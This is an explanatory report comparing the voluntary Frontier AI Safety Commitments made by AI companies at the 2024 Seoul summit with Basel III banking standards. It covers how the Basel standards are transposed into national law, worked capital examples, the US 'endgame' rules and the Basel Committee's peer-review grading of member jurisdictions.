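# AI safety commitments signed by companies compared with financial standards addressed to regulators

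## Two kinds of international commitment: addressed to regulators or signed by companies

There are two common ways to make an international commitment on how firms should handle serious risks without a treaty. In banking, an international committee agrees on a standard and asks national authorities to impose it on their countries' banks. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build the most capable systems have often made public commitments themselves. For example, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

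The two arrangements differ in what happens when someone falls short. The international standards known as Basel III set a bank's minimum capital, roughly the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, at 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits and supervises many US banks, describes the consequences for a US bank that drops below the same level. The bank may not pay dividends, may grow only within narrow limits, and needs permission to buy other firms or open branches. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee that plan. For banks in the Federal Reserve System, such restrictions start immediately on notice, under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's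 online code. Below 6 percent, the FDIC can make a bank sell new shares or dismiss its directors and senior executives. Once tangible equity falls to 2 percent of total assets or less, the authorities must wind the bank up or take it over, unless the FDIC finds that a delay would serve the deposit insurance fund.

Companies that signed at Seoul undertook to publish a safety framework, a document on how they will measure and limit severe risks from their models, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that works on the safety of such models, tracks who has done so in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that shows six signers with no published framework. Four of the six were among the original 16 signers: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some may have published since. The Seoul text gives no official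 body the job of collecting the frameworks, following up on late ones or penalising anyone.

A late document is less serious than a bank running out of capital, but the comparison has the same result for a more serious breach. The signers promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and the text names nobody who could stop a company that went ahead anyway.

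### The parties

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes the main international standards on how banks should guard against failure. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus and has a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Members send senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions, and many of the people who agree to a Basel standard run the agencies that will later apply it.

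The charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2012) gives it the wider task of coordinating national financial authorities and standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee. The G20 governments set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, as a stronger successor to an earlier forum. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. Member jurisdictions commit to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews.

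A banking supervisor is the national (or, in the euro area, partly supranational) authority that oversees individual banks. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets out what a supervisor should be able to do. It should have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, and be able to impose sanctions and revoke the bank's licence. It should use its powers when a bank falls below a required ratio, and the Committee wants national law to guard against supervisors delaying corrective action for too long. These are criteria for good supervision, and countries meet them to varying degrees.

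A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and analyse, among many other things. The companies that signed the commitments at Seoul included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

An AI summit is an intergovernmental meeting to which companies, academics and civil society groups are also invited. The series began at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Membership varies between meetings, and the summits produce declarations and voluntary commitments, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls the summits a "key generative process" for voluntary commitments.

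The AI Seoul Summit produced separate documents for governments and companies, and neither set of commitments was a mechanism for enforcing the other. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). According to the UK government's summary, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the states that signed the ministerial statement agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk and to work with companies on safeguards. The summary does not mention any state agreeing to turn the companies' promises into national rules.

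### Soft law on both sides

At the international level, neither the financial standards nor the AI commitments are legally binding. The Basel Committee states in its charter that its decisions "do not have legal force". Under its article on legal effect, the FSB's charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The Seoul signers called their undertakings "voluntary commitments", according to the copy of the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. None of these texts is a treaty, and no international court could enforce any of them.

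Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms that others expect the parties to follow but that do not legally bind them. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) places soft law on a spectrum between fully binding treaties and purely political positions. Its definition covers nonbinding rules that help to interpret binding ones, as well as promises that "create expectations about future conduct". One of its examples is the first Basel accord on bank capital. The paper is about states, so applying the term to a company's pledge stretches it a little, but this seems reasonable because the pledge is written, public and specific enough for outsiders to expect something from it.

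Guzman and Meyer give several reasons for negotiating a text at length and then declaring it nonbinding, and two of them apply to both banking and AI. The first is the damage a breach causes. A state that breaks an international rule loses reputation, may face retaliation, and may find that other states stop complying too. Much of this loss brings no matching gain to the injured side. Hard law increases these losses, which deters more breaches but does more damage when one happens. The second reason is uncertainty. Parties who suspect that a rule will later prove wrong may want one that they can easily leave or change. The Seoul signers reserved this freedom by stating that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public.

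The freedom to change course is especially dangerous among competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, points out that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Banks compete too, and a country with lax capital rules could give its own banks an advantage. To address this, the Basel Committee sets a common minimum, which members may exceed, and monitors whether each country has adopted it. The Seoul signers share a list of undertakings, but each company sets its own risk thresholds.

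### The two chains

What separates Basel from Seoul, then, is the addressee, the party that is supposed to act on the text. A regulator-addressed standard is an international text that asks national authorities to impose rules on firms. A company-signed commitment is a public promise that a firm makes in its own name. Drawn as chains, they look like this:

- Basel Committee → national authority → bank
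- Summit hosts → company

A Basel standard is addressed to a national authority, but its target, the party whose conduct it is meant to change, is the bank. The authority acts as an intermediary between the rule-maker and the bank. It writes the nonbinding standard into domestic law or regulation, a step known as transposition, and the resulting rules legally bind the bank.

The Seoul commitments are addressed to the same companies whose conduct they are meant to change. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured commitment" from the 16 firms. This is a fair description of a host's role, which is to convene the companies, persuade them to sign and publish their names. The text gives the hosts no continuing role after that.

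Basel standards can also fail at the national level, where an authority may adopt a standard late, adopt only the parts it likes, or adopt all of it but enforce it weakly. Under the Committee's charter, members may depart from the literal text but should seek the closest equivalent they can. Still, the standards have been widely adopted. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance*, a scholarly chapter on the Committee's legal nature, notes that countries outside the membership also implement them, although the Committee has no treaty behind it and no legal personality.

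A harder objection is that a commitment's addressee may not determine how well it works. Many international texts on AI are already addressed to governments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of such texts, gives two prominent examples: the 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, and the one from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO asked its member states to apply its text voluntarily, through legislation or other measures. Neither recommendation has produced anything like a bank supervisor for AI developers.

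When the Basel banking standards were introduced, national authorities already had legal power over banks. The Basel ratios gave these authorities a number to enforce, and Committee members had agreed to let others review their rules. In May 2024, most governments had no comparable authority over AI developers, so a summit host who wanted a standard addressed to regulators would have had few regulators to send it to. Basel and Seoul therefore differ partly because banking is an old, regulated industry and AI is a new one, and not only because of the choice of addressee.

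### Three questions for each case

Three questions help to separate the effect of whom a commitment is addressed to from the effects of everything else: who is accountable for a breach and to whom, who checks compliance, and how the commitment becomes domestic law.

Full accountability requires a party that must explain a breach, a body entitled to demand the explanation, and something that body can do if the explanation is poor. A country that fails to adopt a Basel standard answers to its peers on the Committee, who can embarrass it but cannot fine it. A bank that breaks the resulting national rule answers to its supervisor. The Seoul signers also promised to be "accountable", but they described this as internal governance, with roles, responsibilities and resources assigned inside the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the accountability of the AI laboratories'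 voluntary commitments as "failing", partly because the companies can revise them unilaterally. That rating is a qualitative judgement, but readers can easily confirm from the Seoul text that unilateral revision is possible. Public criticism provides partial accountability at most, since a company can wait for it to pass.

Monitoring can happen at two levels, and a case may have one without the other. Jurisdiction-level review checks whether a country's rules match an international standard, while firm-level review checks whether a company did what it promised. A good monitor is independent of the party under review, can see more than that party chooses to publish, and returns regularly. Bank supervisors have access to internal records, but outsiders reviewing AI companies have mostly had to work from published documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts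 twelve companies with published policies and compares the policies clause by clause. The comparison is useful, but it cannot establish whether the companies followed their policies. The Seoul text lets signers decide whether outsiders take part in assessing their risks and adherence, and asks them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders do so.

A voluntary commitment is converted when it becomes legally enforceable. Basel standards are normally converted by transposition, which the Committee expects within a set period. A company's pledge has no designated route, but a legislature can copy it into a statute, a customer can write it into a contract, or a consumer protection agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. Showing that a commitment has been converted requires identifying the legal provision, the party it binds and who can enforce it. It also requires establishing how much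 of the original promise became enforceable, because a law can require a company to publish a framework while leaving the contents to the company. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the developer still describes its own thresholds in it.

Several people at Seoul expected from the start that the voluntary commitments would be turned into binding rules. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that the voluntary commitment would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said that it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Wildeford argues more generally in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary trial gives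 lawmakers evidence that a practice is workable before they codify it. This is plausible, but a pledge does not make anyone pass a law, and a government may equally well treat it as a reason to wait.

Few arrangements fit either kind exactly. For example, the G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that companies have not signed it in the way they signed some national commitments, yet since February 2025 they have been able to report through the OECD on how they follow it. Others between the two kinds are the FX Global Code for currency traders, the Equator Principles for banks that finance large projects, and the OECD's National Contact Points, which hear complaints about companies. The AI examples are the White House accord of September 2026, the Paris Call,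 the EU Code of Practice, and the US state laws that make developers' own safety frameworks enforceable.

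## Basel III: from a committee text to a bank's capital requirement

Basel III is a set of banking standards that the Basel Committee drew up after the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee published the core standards in 2010 and the final parts in December 2017. Under one of the rules, a bank must have common equity worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Banks in Paris, New York and Tokyo must now meet this minimum, although the Committee has no power to force them to comply.

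### Agreement in Basel

The charter of the Basel Committee (2018) gives its decisions no legal force but commits members to implementing the standards at home on the Committee's timetable. Members should also promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests" in the Committee's work. The Committee expects full implementation by its members and "their internationally active banks". The banks have made no commitment of their own, so a bank that ignored a Basel standard its country had not yet adopted would not be breaking the law or a promise.

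The Committee must put every draft standard out for public comment, normally for 90 days, and it generally publishes the responses. Major decisions also go to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. The process is slow, and because the Committee decides by consensus, any member can hold out for a weaker text. However, every authority that will have to apply the standard has accepted it.

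Supervisors had a practical reason to limit their own discretion in this way. According to the Basel Committee's history, its members worried during the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s that the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling just as risks were growing. They resolved to stop the decline and to measure capital in more similar ways.

### Transposition in the EU and the US

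The EU puts Basel standards into law through a regulation and a directive. The Capital Requirements Regulation, which applies directly to banks in every member state, contains the 4.5 percent minimum. The Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must implement through their own laws, contains the buffers that banks hold on top of the minimum, along with many of the supervisors' powers and penalties. A French bank must therefore meet its minimum under an EU regulation and its buffers under French law, which implements an EU directive based on a Basel standard. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, neither of which has a seat on the Basel Committee, adopt both EU texts.

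In the US, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, write the capital rules under powers that Congress has already given them. They publish a proposal, take public comments and then adopt a final rule. The US has been much slower than the EU on the final parts of Basel III, even though all three agencies belong to the Basel Committee.

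### A bank with 100 billion in risk-weighted assets

Common equity is, roughly, the money shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses first. A bank can meet part of the 8 percent minimum for total capital with other instruments, such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits, but it must meet the 4.5 percent minimum with common equity alone. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness and adds up the results. At a weight of 100 percent, a loan of 1 million to a company counts as 1 million, while a safe government bond may count as nothing.

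A bank with 100 billion in risk-weighted assets, in any currency, needs 4.5 billion of common equity to meet the Basel III minimum. Basel III adds a capital conservation buffer of 2.5 percent, or 2.5 billion, which a bank should build up in good years so that it can absorb losses in bad ones. If the bank is also important to the global financial system, it must hold an additional surcharge, which in this example is 2 percent, or 2 billion. It must therefore hold 9 billion of common equity in all, assuming it covers the rest of its total capital requirement with other instruments.

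A bank that falls into its buffers may go on lending and taking deposits, but it loses some control over its profits. Basel III divides the range between the minimum and the full requirement into four equal bands. The lower the bank falls, the more of its earnings it must keep:

| Common equity held (billion) | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| More than 9.0 | No restriction |
| 7.875 to 9.0 | 40% |
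| 6.75 to 7.875 | 60% |
| 5.625 to 6.75 | 80% |
| 4.5 to 5.625 | 100% |
| Less than 4.5 | 100%, and the bank is in breach of the minimum |

Suppose that the bank starts with 9 billion and loses 1.8 billion on bad loans, leaving 7.2 billion, while its risk-weighted assets stay the same. If it has 1 billion of earnings to distribute, it may pay out at most 400 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary staff bonuses combined. The supervisor does not need to show that anyone managed the bank badly, because the limit follows from the ratio. The bank calculates the ratio itself, but the supervisor can inspect the loans behind it.

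A further loss of 3 billion would leave the bank with 4.2 billion, below the minimum. National law determines most of what happens next. A US bank with less than 4.5 percent common equity is undercapitalised, and the authorities begin the sequence of restrictions that the FDIC's manual describes. In the EU, supervisors can restrict the bank's business, order it to raise its capital and, as a last resort, withdraw its licence. EU law also allows fines of up to 10 percent of a bank's annual net turnover, including for payouts that the buffer rules forbid.

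Actual requirements are more complicated than this. In the US, the surcharge applies to the holding company at the top of a banking group, while the FDIC's sequence applies to the insured bank inside it, so a group could be short of capital at one level and not at the other. For large US banks, the Federal Reserve also replaces the flat 2.5 percent buffer with one based on stress tests, which cannot be lower than 2.5 percent. Supervisors in many countries add requirements for risks specific to a particular bank. Most large banks hold more capital than the total required, since having to cut their dividends may alarm investors.

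### The yearly list of systemically important banks

The 2 percent surcharge in the example depends on a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could seriously damage the global financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the list each November. According to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the FSB draws up the list in consultation with the Basel Committee and national authorities, using the Committee's method. The Committee publishes thirteen indicators for each bank it assesses, and the cut-off scores that sort the G-SIBs into five buckets. The surcharge is 1 percent in the lowest bucket, rises in steps of half a point to 2.5 percent in the fourth, and is 3.5 percent in the fifth.

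The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) lists sixteen in the first bucket, seven in the second and five in the third. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth, and the fifth is empty. Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from the second to the first.

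Although the FSB's list names individual banks rather than addressing governments, a bank's duty to hold the extra capital still comes from its home authority. On the day the list appeared, BNP Paribas (2026) announced that the French supervisor, the ACPR, had notified it of a surcharge of 2 percent from 1 January 2028. If the ACPR had sent no such notice, the FSB could have complained to France, but it could not have made BNP Paribas hold more capital.

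The bank's announcement also shows that a national authority can require a buffer independently of the list. France separately classes BNP Paribas as important to its domestic economy and will require a 2 percent buffer on that ground too, from the same date. Only the higher of the two buffers counts, so the move to the third bucket will not increase the capital the bank must hold against its risk-weighted assets in 2028. The move will probably matter more for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores risk weights. BNP Paribas expects its leverage requirement to rise from 3.85 to 4.10 percent if its classification and bank-specific requirement stay the same. The bank describes itself as well above its requirements. Its common equity, at 12.91 percent of risk-weighted assets, supports that description, but its September 2026 leverage ratio of 4.44 percent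 would leave a margin of only about a third of a percentage point in 2028.

The timing of surcharge changes favours the banks. When a bank moves up a bucket, it has about fourteen months before the higher surcharge applies. When it moves down, the lower surcharge applies immediately unless its national authority delays it. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that MUFG's surcharge falls to 1 percent under the 2026 list. Banks on the list must also be able to absorb further losses with debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails, and they must help plan for their own orderly failure.

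The US capital surcharge on global systemically important banks (G-Sibs) has exceeded the Basel minimum for years. Six US banks face a higher surcharge under US rules than under the Basel method, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). The Federal Reserve wants to change its calculation, which could narrow the gap.

Some of the changes respond to how banks adjust to the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would average certain indicators over the year, because measuring them only at year-end gives banks an incentive to trim their figures temporarily. Surcharges would also move in steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point. For the bank in the example, crossing a threshold would then raise its capital requirement by 100 million instead of 500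 million, so it would have less reason to rearrange its business to stay just below one.

### The US "endgame"

Basel standards can be weakened while countries turn them into national rules, because banks have a strong incentive to argue for milder requirements during that time. The best-known example is the US dispute over the final parts of Basel III, known there as the "Basel III endgame".

The US agencies adopted the core of Basel III in 2013, and the minimum, the buffers and the surcharge have continued to bind US banks throughout this dispute. Nobody in it is proposing to abolish the 4.5 percent minimum. The final parts of Basel III mostly concern the denominator of the capital ratio, risk-weighted assets. Large banks had used their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, so banks with similar assets could have quite different requirements. The 2017 text limits the use of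 such models. Members were to apply it from January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

The US agencies missed both dates and published their first proposal in July 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the holding companies it covered, and a softer 2024 version would have raised them by 9 percent for the G-SIBs. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined the 2024 version in a speech, but the agencies never formally proposed it.

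In March 2026, under new leadership, the US banking agencies started again. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) presents three proposals, one of which would implement "the final components of the Basel III agreement". The agencies expect the proposals to "modestly decrease" overall capital in the banking system but leave it well above its pre-crisis level. The new proposals also rescinded the 2023 one, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a think tank commentary that welcomed the change. A short Chinese news item, 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), puts the reduction in banks' requirements at about 5 percent.

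The bank that must hold 9 billion would have needed another 1.44 billion under a 16 percent rise, or another 810 million under a 9 percent rise. A 5 percent cut would free 450 million. These figures are rough, since the three estimates cover different groups of banks and individual banks would differ a great deal. Still, US plans based on the same Basel text differ by nearly 2 billion for a bank of this size, and two would have raised its requirement while the third would lower it.

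The industry clearly pushed hard against the 2023 proposal, but the record does not show how much of the result its lobbying caused. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the proposal's failure to widespread opposition from Congress, the banking industry and Federal Reserve governors. The governors had votes, and some of them may simply have thought that the proposal was bad policy. The analysis also notes that the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text and would have raised capital standards significantly. Some of what the agencies gave up was therefore their own policy, and dropping it was not a retreat from Basel.

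Banks and their allies kept pressing for changes after the agencies had conceded most of what they wanted. Wolak (2026), in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, reports that in June 2026 banking and housing finance groups asked for further changes and for a start no earlier than 2028. Among other things, they objected to the proposed 250 percent risk weight for mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to fees for collecting other lenders' mortgage payments. The agencies had proposed this risk weight when they offered to stop making banks deduct any of these assets from their capital.

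Comments like these are a lawful part of US rulemaking, and the Basel Committee also invites them on its own drafts. But a bank lobbying in Basel has to persuade a committee of 28 jurisdictions, while at home it needs to persuade only its own regulators, or enough members of Congress to worry those regulators.

Risk weights also give a country a less visible way to ease its rules. One of the March proposals, which is mainly for banks below the largest size, would lower the weight on corporate loans from 100 to 95 percent. A bank with 100 billion in such loans and no surcharge needs 7 billion of common equity today. Under the proposal it would need 6.65 billion, even though the minimum and the buffer would stay at 4.5 and 2.5 percent. The change may be consistent with Basel, whose standards are meant for internationally active banks. But someone who looked only at the headline ratios would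 miss it, which is one reason the Committee has members' rules examined in detail.

The delay has also affected other countries. The EU applied most of the final parts from January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the rules for banks' trading activities twice, finally to January 2027. It wanted to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage while the US had not acted. This fits quite well with Guzman and Meyer's point that one state's breach can lead others to stop complying, though the EU has postponed one part of the package and has not abandoned it.

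Officials who agree to a standard also cannot bind their successors. Three people have served as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision since the Committee finished Basel III, and they have wanted different things. A commitment signed by a company avoids this problem. The Seoul signers were committed from the day they signed, and no legislature or agency had to act first. They were also committed only to terms they had accepted, while a US bank will eventually have to obey the final capital rule whether or not it agrees with it.

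Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish that rule shortly, but gave no date. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that the Board is due to vote on 10 December. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also have to adopt the parts that the three agencies proposed jointly. Banks then need a date from which to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the proposal did not contain one, and that without a deadline banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources even to begin preparing.

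## How the Basel Committee and the FSB check their members

Lax capital rules can give a country's banks an advantage, so other countries have a reason to check those rules. Since 2012, under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), the Basel Committee has had officials from other members review each member's rules and has published a grade for each.

One part of the programme tracks members' progress using their own reports. According to the Basel Committee, three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published rules for all the final parts of Basel III by 30 September 2026, and 47 percent had them all in force. These figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its entry since 2021. This tracking shows whether a country has a rule on market risk, for example, but not whether the rule is as strict as the Basel text, which peer reviews assess.

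### A review, step by step

A review takes about a year and follows the procedure in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country's authorities first compare their rules with the standard. The Committee's secretary general chooses a senior official to lead the team, and the secretariat chooses the assessors, typically six for a review of capital rules. The assessors come from other regulators and supervisors and must be independent of the country under review. They might still be somewhat lenient, because they are grading colleagues and their own countries will be reviewed too.

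For each provision of the Basel text, the assessors look for an equivalent in domestic law. One assessor flags everything that is not clearly compliant, and a second drops any flagged differences in wording that would change nothing in practice. Domestic rules count only if they are public, binding on banks and likely to survive a challenge in court, so a guidance letter that banks may ignore does not count.

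The team then estimates how much each deviation matters, using data from a sample of banks that normally covers at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets. For example, a bank with 9 billion of common equity and 100 billion in risk-weighted assets reports a ratio of 9 percent. If national law lets it leave out exposures that would add 5 billion to its risk-weighted assets under Basel, its ratio on the Basel definition would be 9 divided by 105, or about 8.6 percent, so the national rule raises the reported ratio by about 0.4 percentage points. The team adds up such effects where it has the data and uses its judgement elsewhere. It also considers whether a deviation that is harmless now could become important within three years. A country gets no credit for being stricter than Basel in other areas.

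Each component of the standard gets one of four grades, and so does the country's implementation as a whole:

| Grade | Effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

As a rule of thumb, the overall grade can be at most one notch above the worst component. Until 2025 the Committee called the third grade, which is still the second lowest, "materially non-compliant". It changed this to a milder-sounding name, "for greater clarity" according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), the previous edition of the Handbook.

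The country under review sees the draft report and can still amend its rules, but only amendments finalized by a cut-off date, roughly three months before publication, can improve its grade. A separate group of reviewers checks the draft, and the full Committee then approves it by consensus. The country may comment at the Committee's meeting but takes no part in the decision. If other members disagree, their views go into a footnote. The Committee publishes the report with the country's reply.

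After publication, the country faces much less pressure. It must report back only if it changes its rules, and the Handbook contains no penalty for leaving them as they are. The Handbook is stricter about delay. In the current reviews of rules on risk-weighted assets, a jurisdiction that has not published final rules by 1 January 2028 for all the parts under review will be listed as non-compliant until it does. For the leverage ratio, the date was 1 January 2026. The 2028 date gives the US agencies a deadline of sorts for their "endgame" rule.

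### The EU's failing grade

In October 2012 the Committee published a preliminary review of the draft EU law. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* reports that the Committee called the draft "materially non-compliant" in two respects. Under the draft, banks might hold too little capital against assets such as low-rated government debt, and some of their capital might be too weak to absorb losses in a crisis. The EU adopted its law in June 2013, and a full review followed.

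A Canadian led that review, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the US. Their report, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), graded eight of 14 components compliant and four largely compliant, including the definition of capital, which had been one of the two problems in 2012. It graded the rules on banks' internal models for credit risk materially non-compliant and the rules on counterparty credit risk non-compliant. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant".

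The lowest component grade came from an exemption for derivatives. A company with a contract such as an interest-rate swap may owe its bank a large sum years later. If the company's credit weakens, the contract loses value for the bank even before any default. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. EU law let banks leave out contracts with pension funds, many public bodies and qualifying non-financial companies, and data from the sample banks confirmed that this materially raised their reported capital ratios.

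The EU's rules on internal models had two main problems. First, Basel allows a bank that uses its own models to leave out only minor parts of its business, but the EU let banks permanently leave out much more, including government debt. That debt could then have a risk weight of zero, whereas a model would normally give it a small positive one. Second, the EU multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. This cancels the effect of the 2.5 percent conservation buffer on top of the 8 percent minimum. For a loan of 1 million at a 100 percent risk weight, the bank needs 80,000 of capital instead of 105,000.

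The assessors acknowledged that some EU rules were tougher than Basel and that most major EU banks were well above the Basel minimums, so the grade did not mean that European banks were short of capital. The assessors depended on the EU for their evidence. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, gave them summary statistics for 20 banks but no figures for individual banks, and they accepted the quality of the data in good faith. As a general principle, though, the EU had the burden of proving that a deviation was not material.

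The grade was nevertheless unusual. According to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary by the think tank Bruegel, the EU was the only jurisdiction that the Committee had not found compliant up to then. The US, whose review appeared on the same day, was graded largely compliant overall although two of its 13 components were materially non-compliant, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded*. Under the current rule of thumb, the EU's one non-compliant component would by itself have ruled out a largely compliant grade.

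In its published reply, the EU praised the assessors' rigour and conceded that the CVA exemption deviated from Basel. It said the Committee was about to revise the CVA standard, so a change in the law was "difficult to justify" until the outcome was known. It rejected some of the other findings outright. One concerned banks that own insurers, where the assessors relied on a clarification that the Committee had issued in December 2011, six months after the European Commission drafted its proposal. The EU had a reasonable complaint, and under the current Handbook a clarification of this kind cannot be the only ground for finding a deviation.

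The argument for waiting on CVA has held up less well. Almost four years after the grade, *Staying alive*, a trade press article, called the exemption "the deviation that will not die". The Committee finished revising the standard in July 2020 and the EU rewrote its capital rules in 2024, but banks may still exclude some of these transactions (EBA, 2025). The discount for small business loans also remains, as do other deviations that generally lower capital requirements, according to *The tower of Basel III*, a comparison of national rules by the consultancy Grant Thornton.

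The EU does at least monitor the risk it has exempted. The EBA reviews how national supervisors deal with CVA risk, and its 2025 follow-up found that all the supervisors had made some progress. But only one had made a specific effort to check whether banks complied with the technical standard on exclusions, according to the EBA's *Competent authorities have made progress in their approaches to the supervision*.

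The Committee has since reviewed other EU rules, including those on liquidity, but its next grade for risk-weighted assets is not due until the second quarter of 2029, more than fourteen years after the last one, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025). The 2014 review worked well as a check, since foreign officials found the deviations, estimated their effect and published a grade that the EU plainly did not want, but it did much less to change the law.

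### Countries that changed their rules in time

Other reviews had more effect, and the cut-off date probably helped. The review of China began in January 2013, and the report came out that September. In July, partly because of the review, China's banking regulator issued further notices that brought its rules closer to the Basel text, according to the Committee's summary in beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). The main changes concerned banks' exposures to central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade, and what banks must disclose about their capital instruments.

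Hong Kong and Mexico also amended their capital and liquidity rules during their reviews. Philstar's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015) reports that Hong Kong's capital rules were then found compliant overall and in 12 of 13 components. These grades alone understate the programme's effect, much of which comes before they are published.

China's banking regulator could change its rules by issuing a notice. In the EU, the officials who dealt with the assessors could fix some details during the review, but removing the CVA exemption would have required a vote by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Companies that hedge with derivatives also wanted to keep the exemption, while few people would have campaigned to save China's old disclosure rules. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but peer review probably works best on technical rules that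 the regulator dealing with the assessors can change on its own authority.

Addressing an international standard to a national authority helps most when the authority has the power to act on it. Even a willing authority may take a long time to close every gap between its rules and the standard. In December 2025, the Basel Committee graded the UK's rules on stable funding and large exposures largely compliant, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The Committee had expected members to apply both standards years earlier.

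### The FSB, the IMF and the World Bank

The Basel reviews cover only the text of the rules. How well supervisors apply them is assessed through the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank examine a country's whole financial system. An FSAP can include a test against the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision, and it covers what supervisors do in practice. FSB members have committed to an assessment about every five years and to publishing the results. Since 2010, the IMF has also required regular financial stability assessments of countries with the most important financial sectors.

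The FSB's peer reviews build on this work. In a country review, officials from other members look at what a country has done about its main FSAP recommendations, usually two or three years later. In a thematic review, they compare how all members have handled one subject, such as bankers' pay. The FSB publishes both kinds of review, which contain recommendations but, unlike the Basel reviews, no overall grade. This makes them harder to sum up in a headline.

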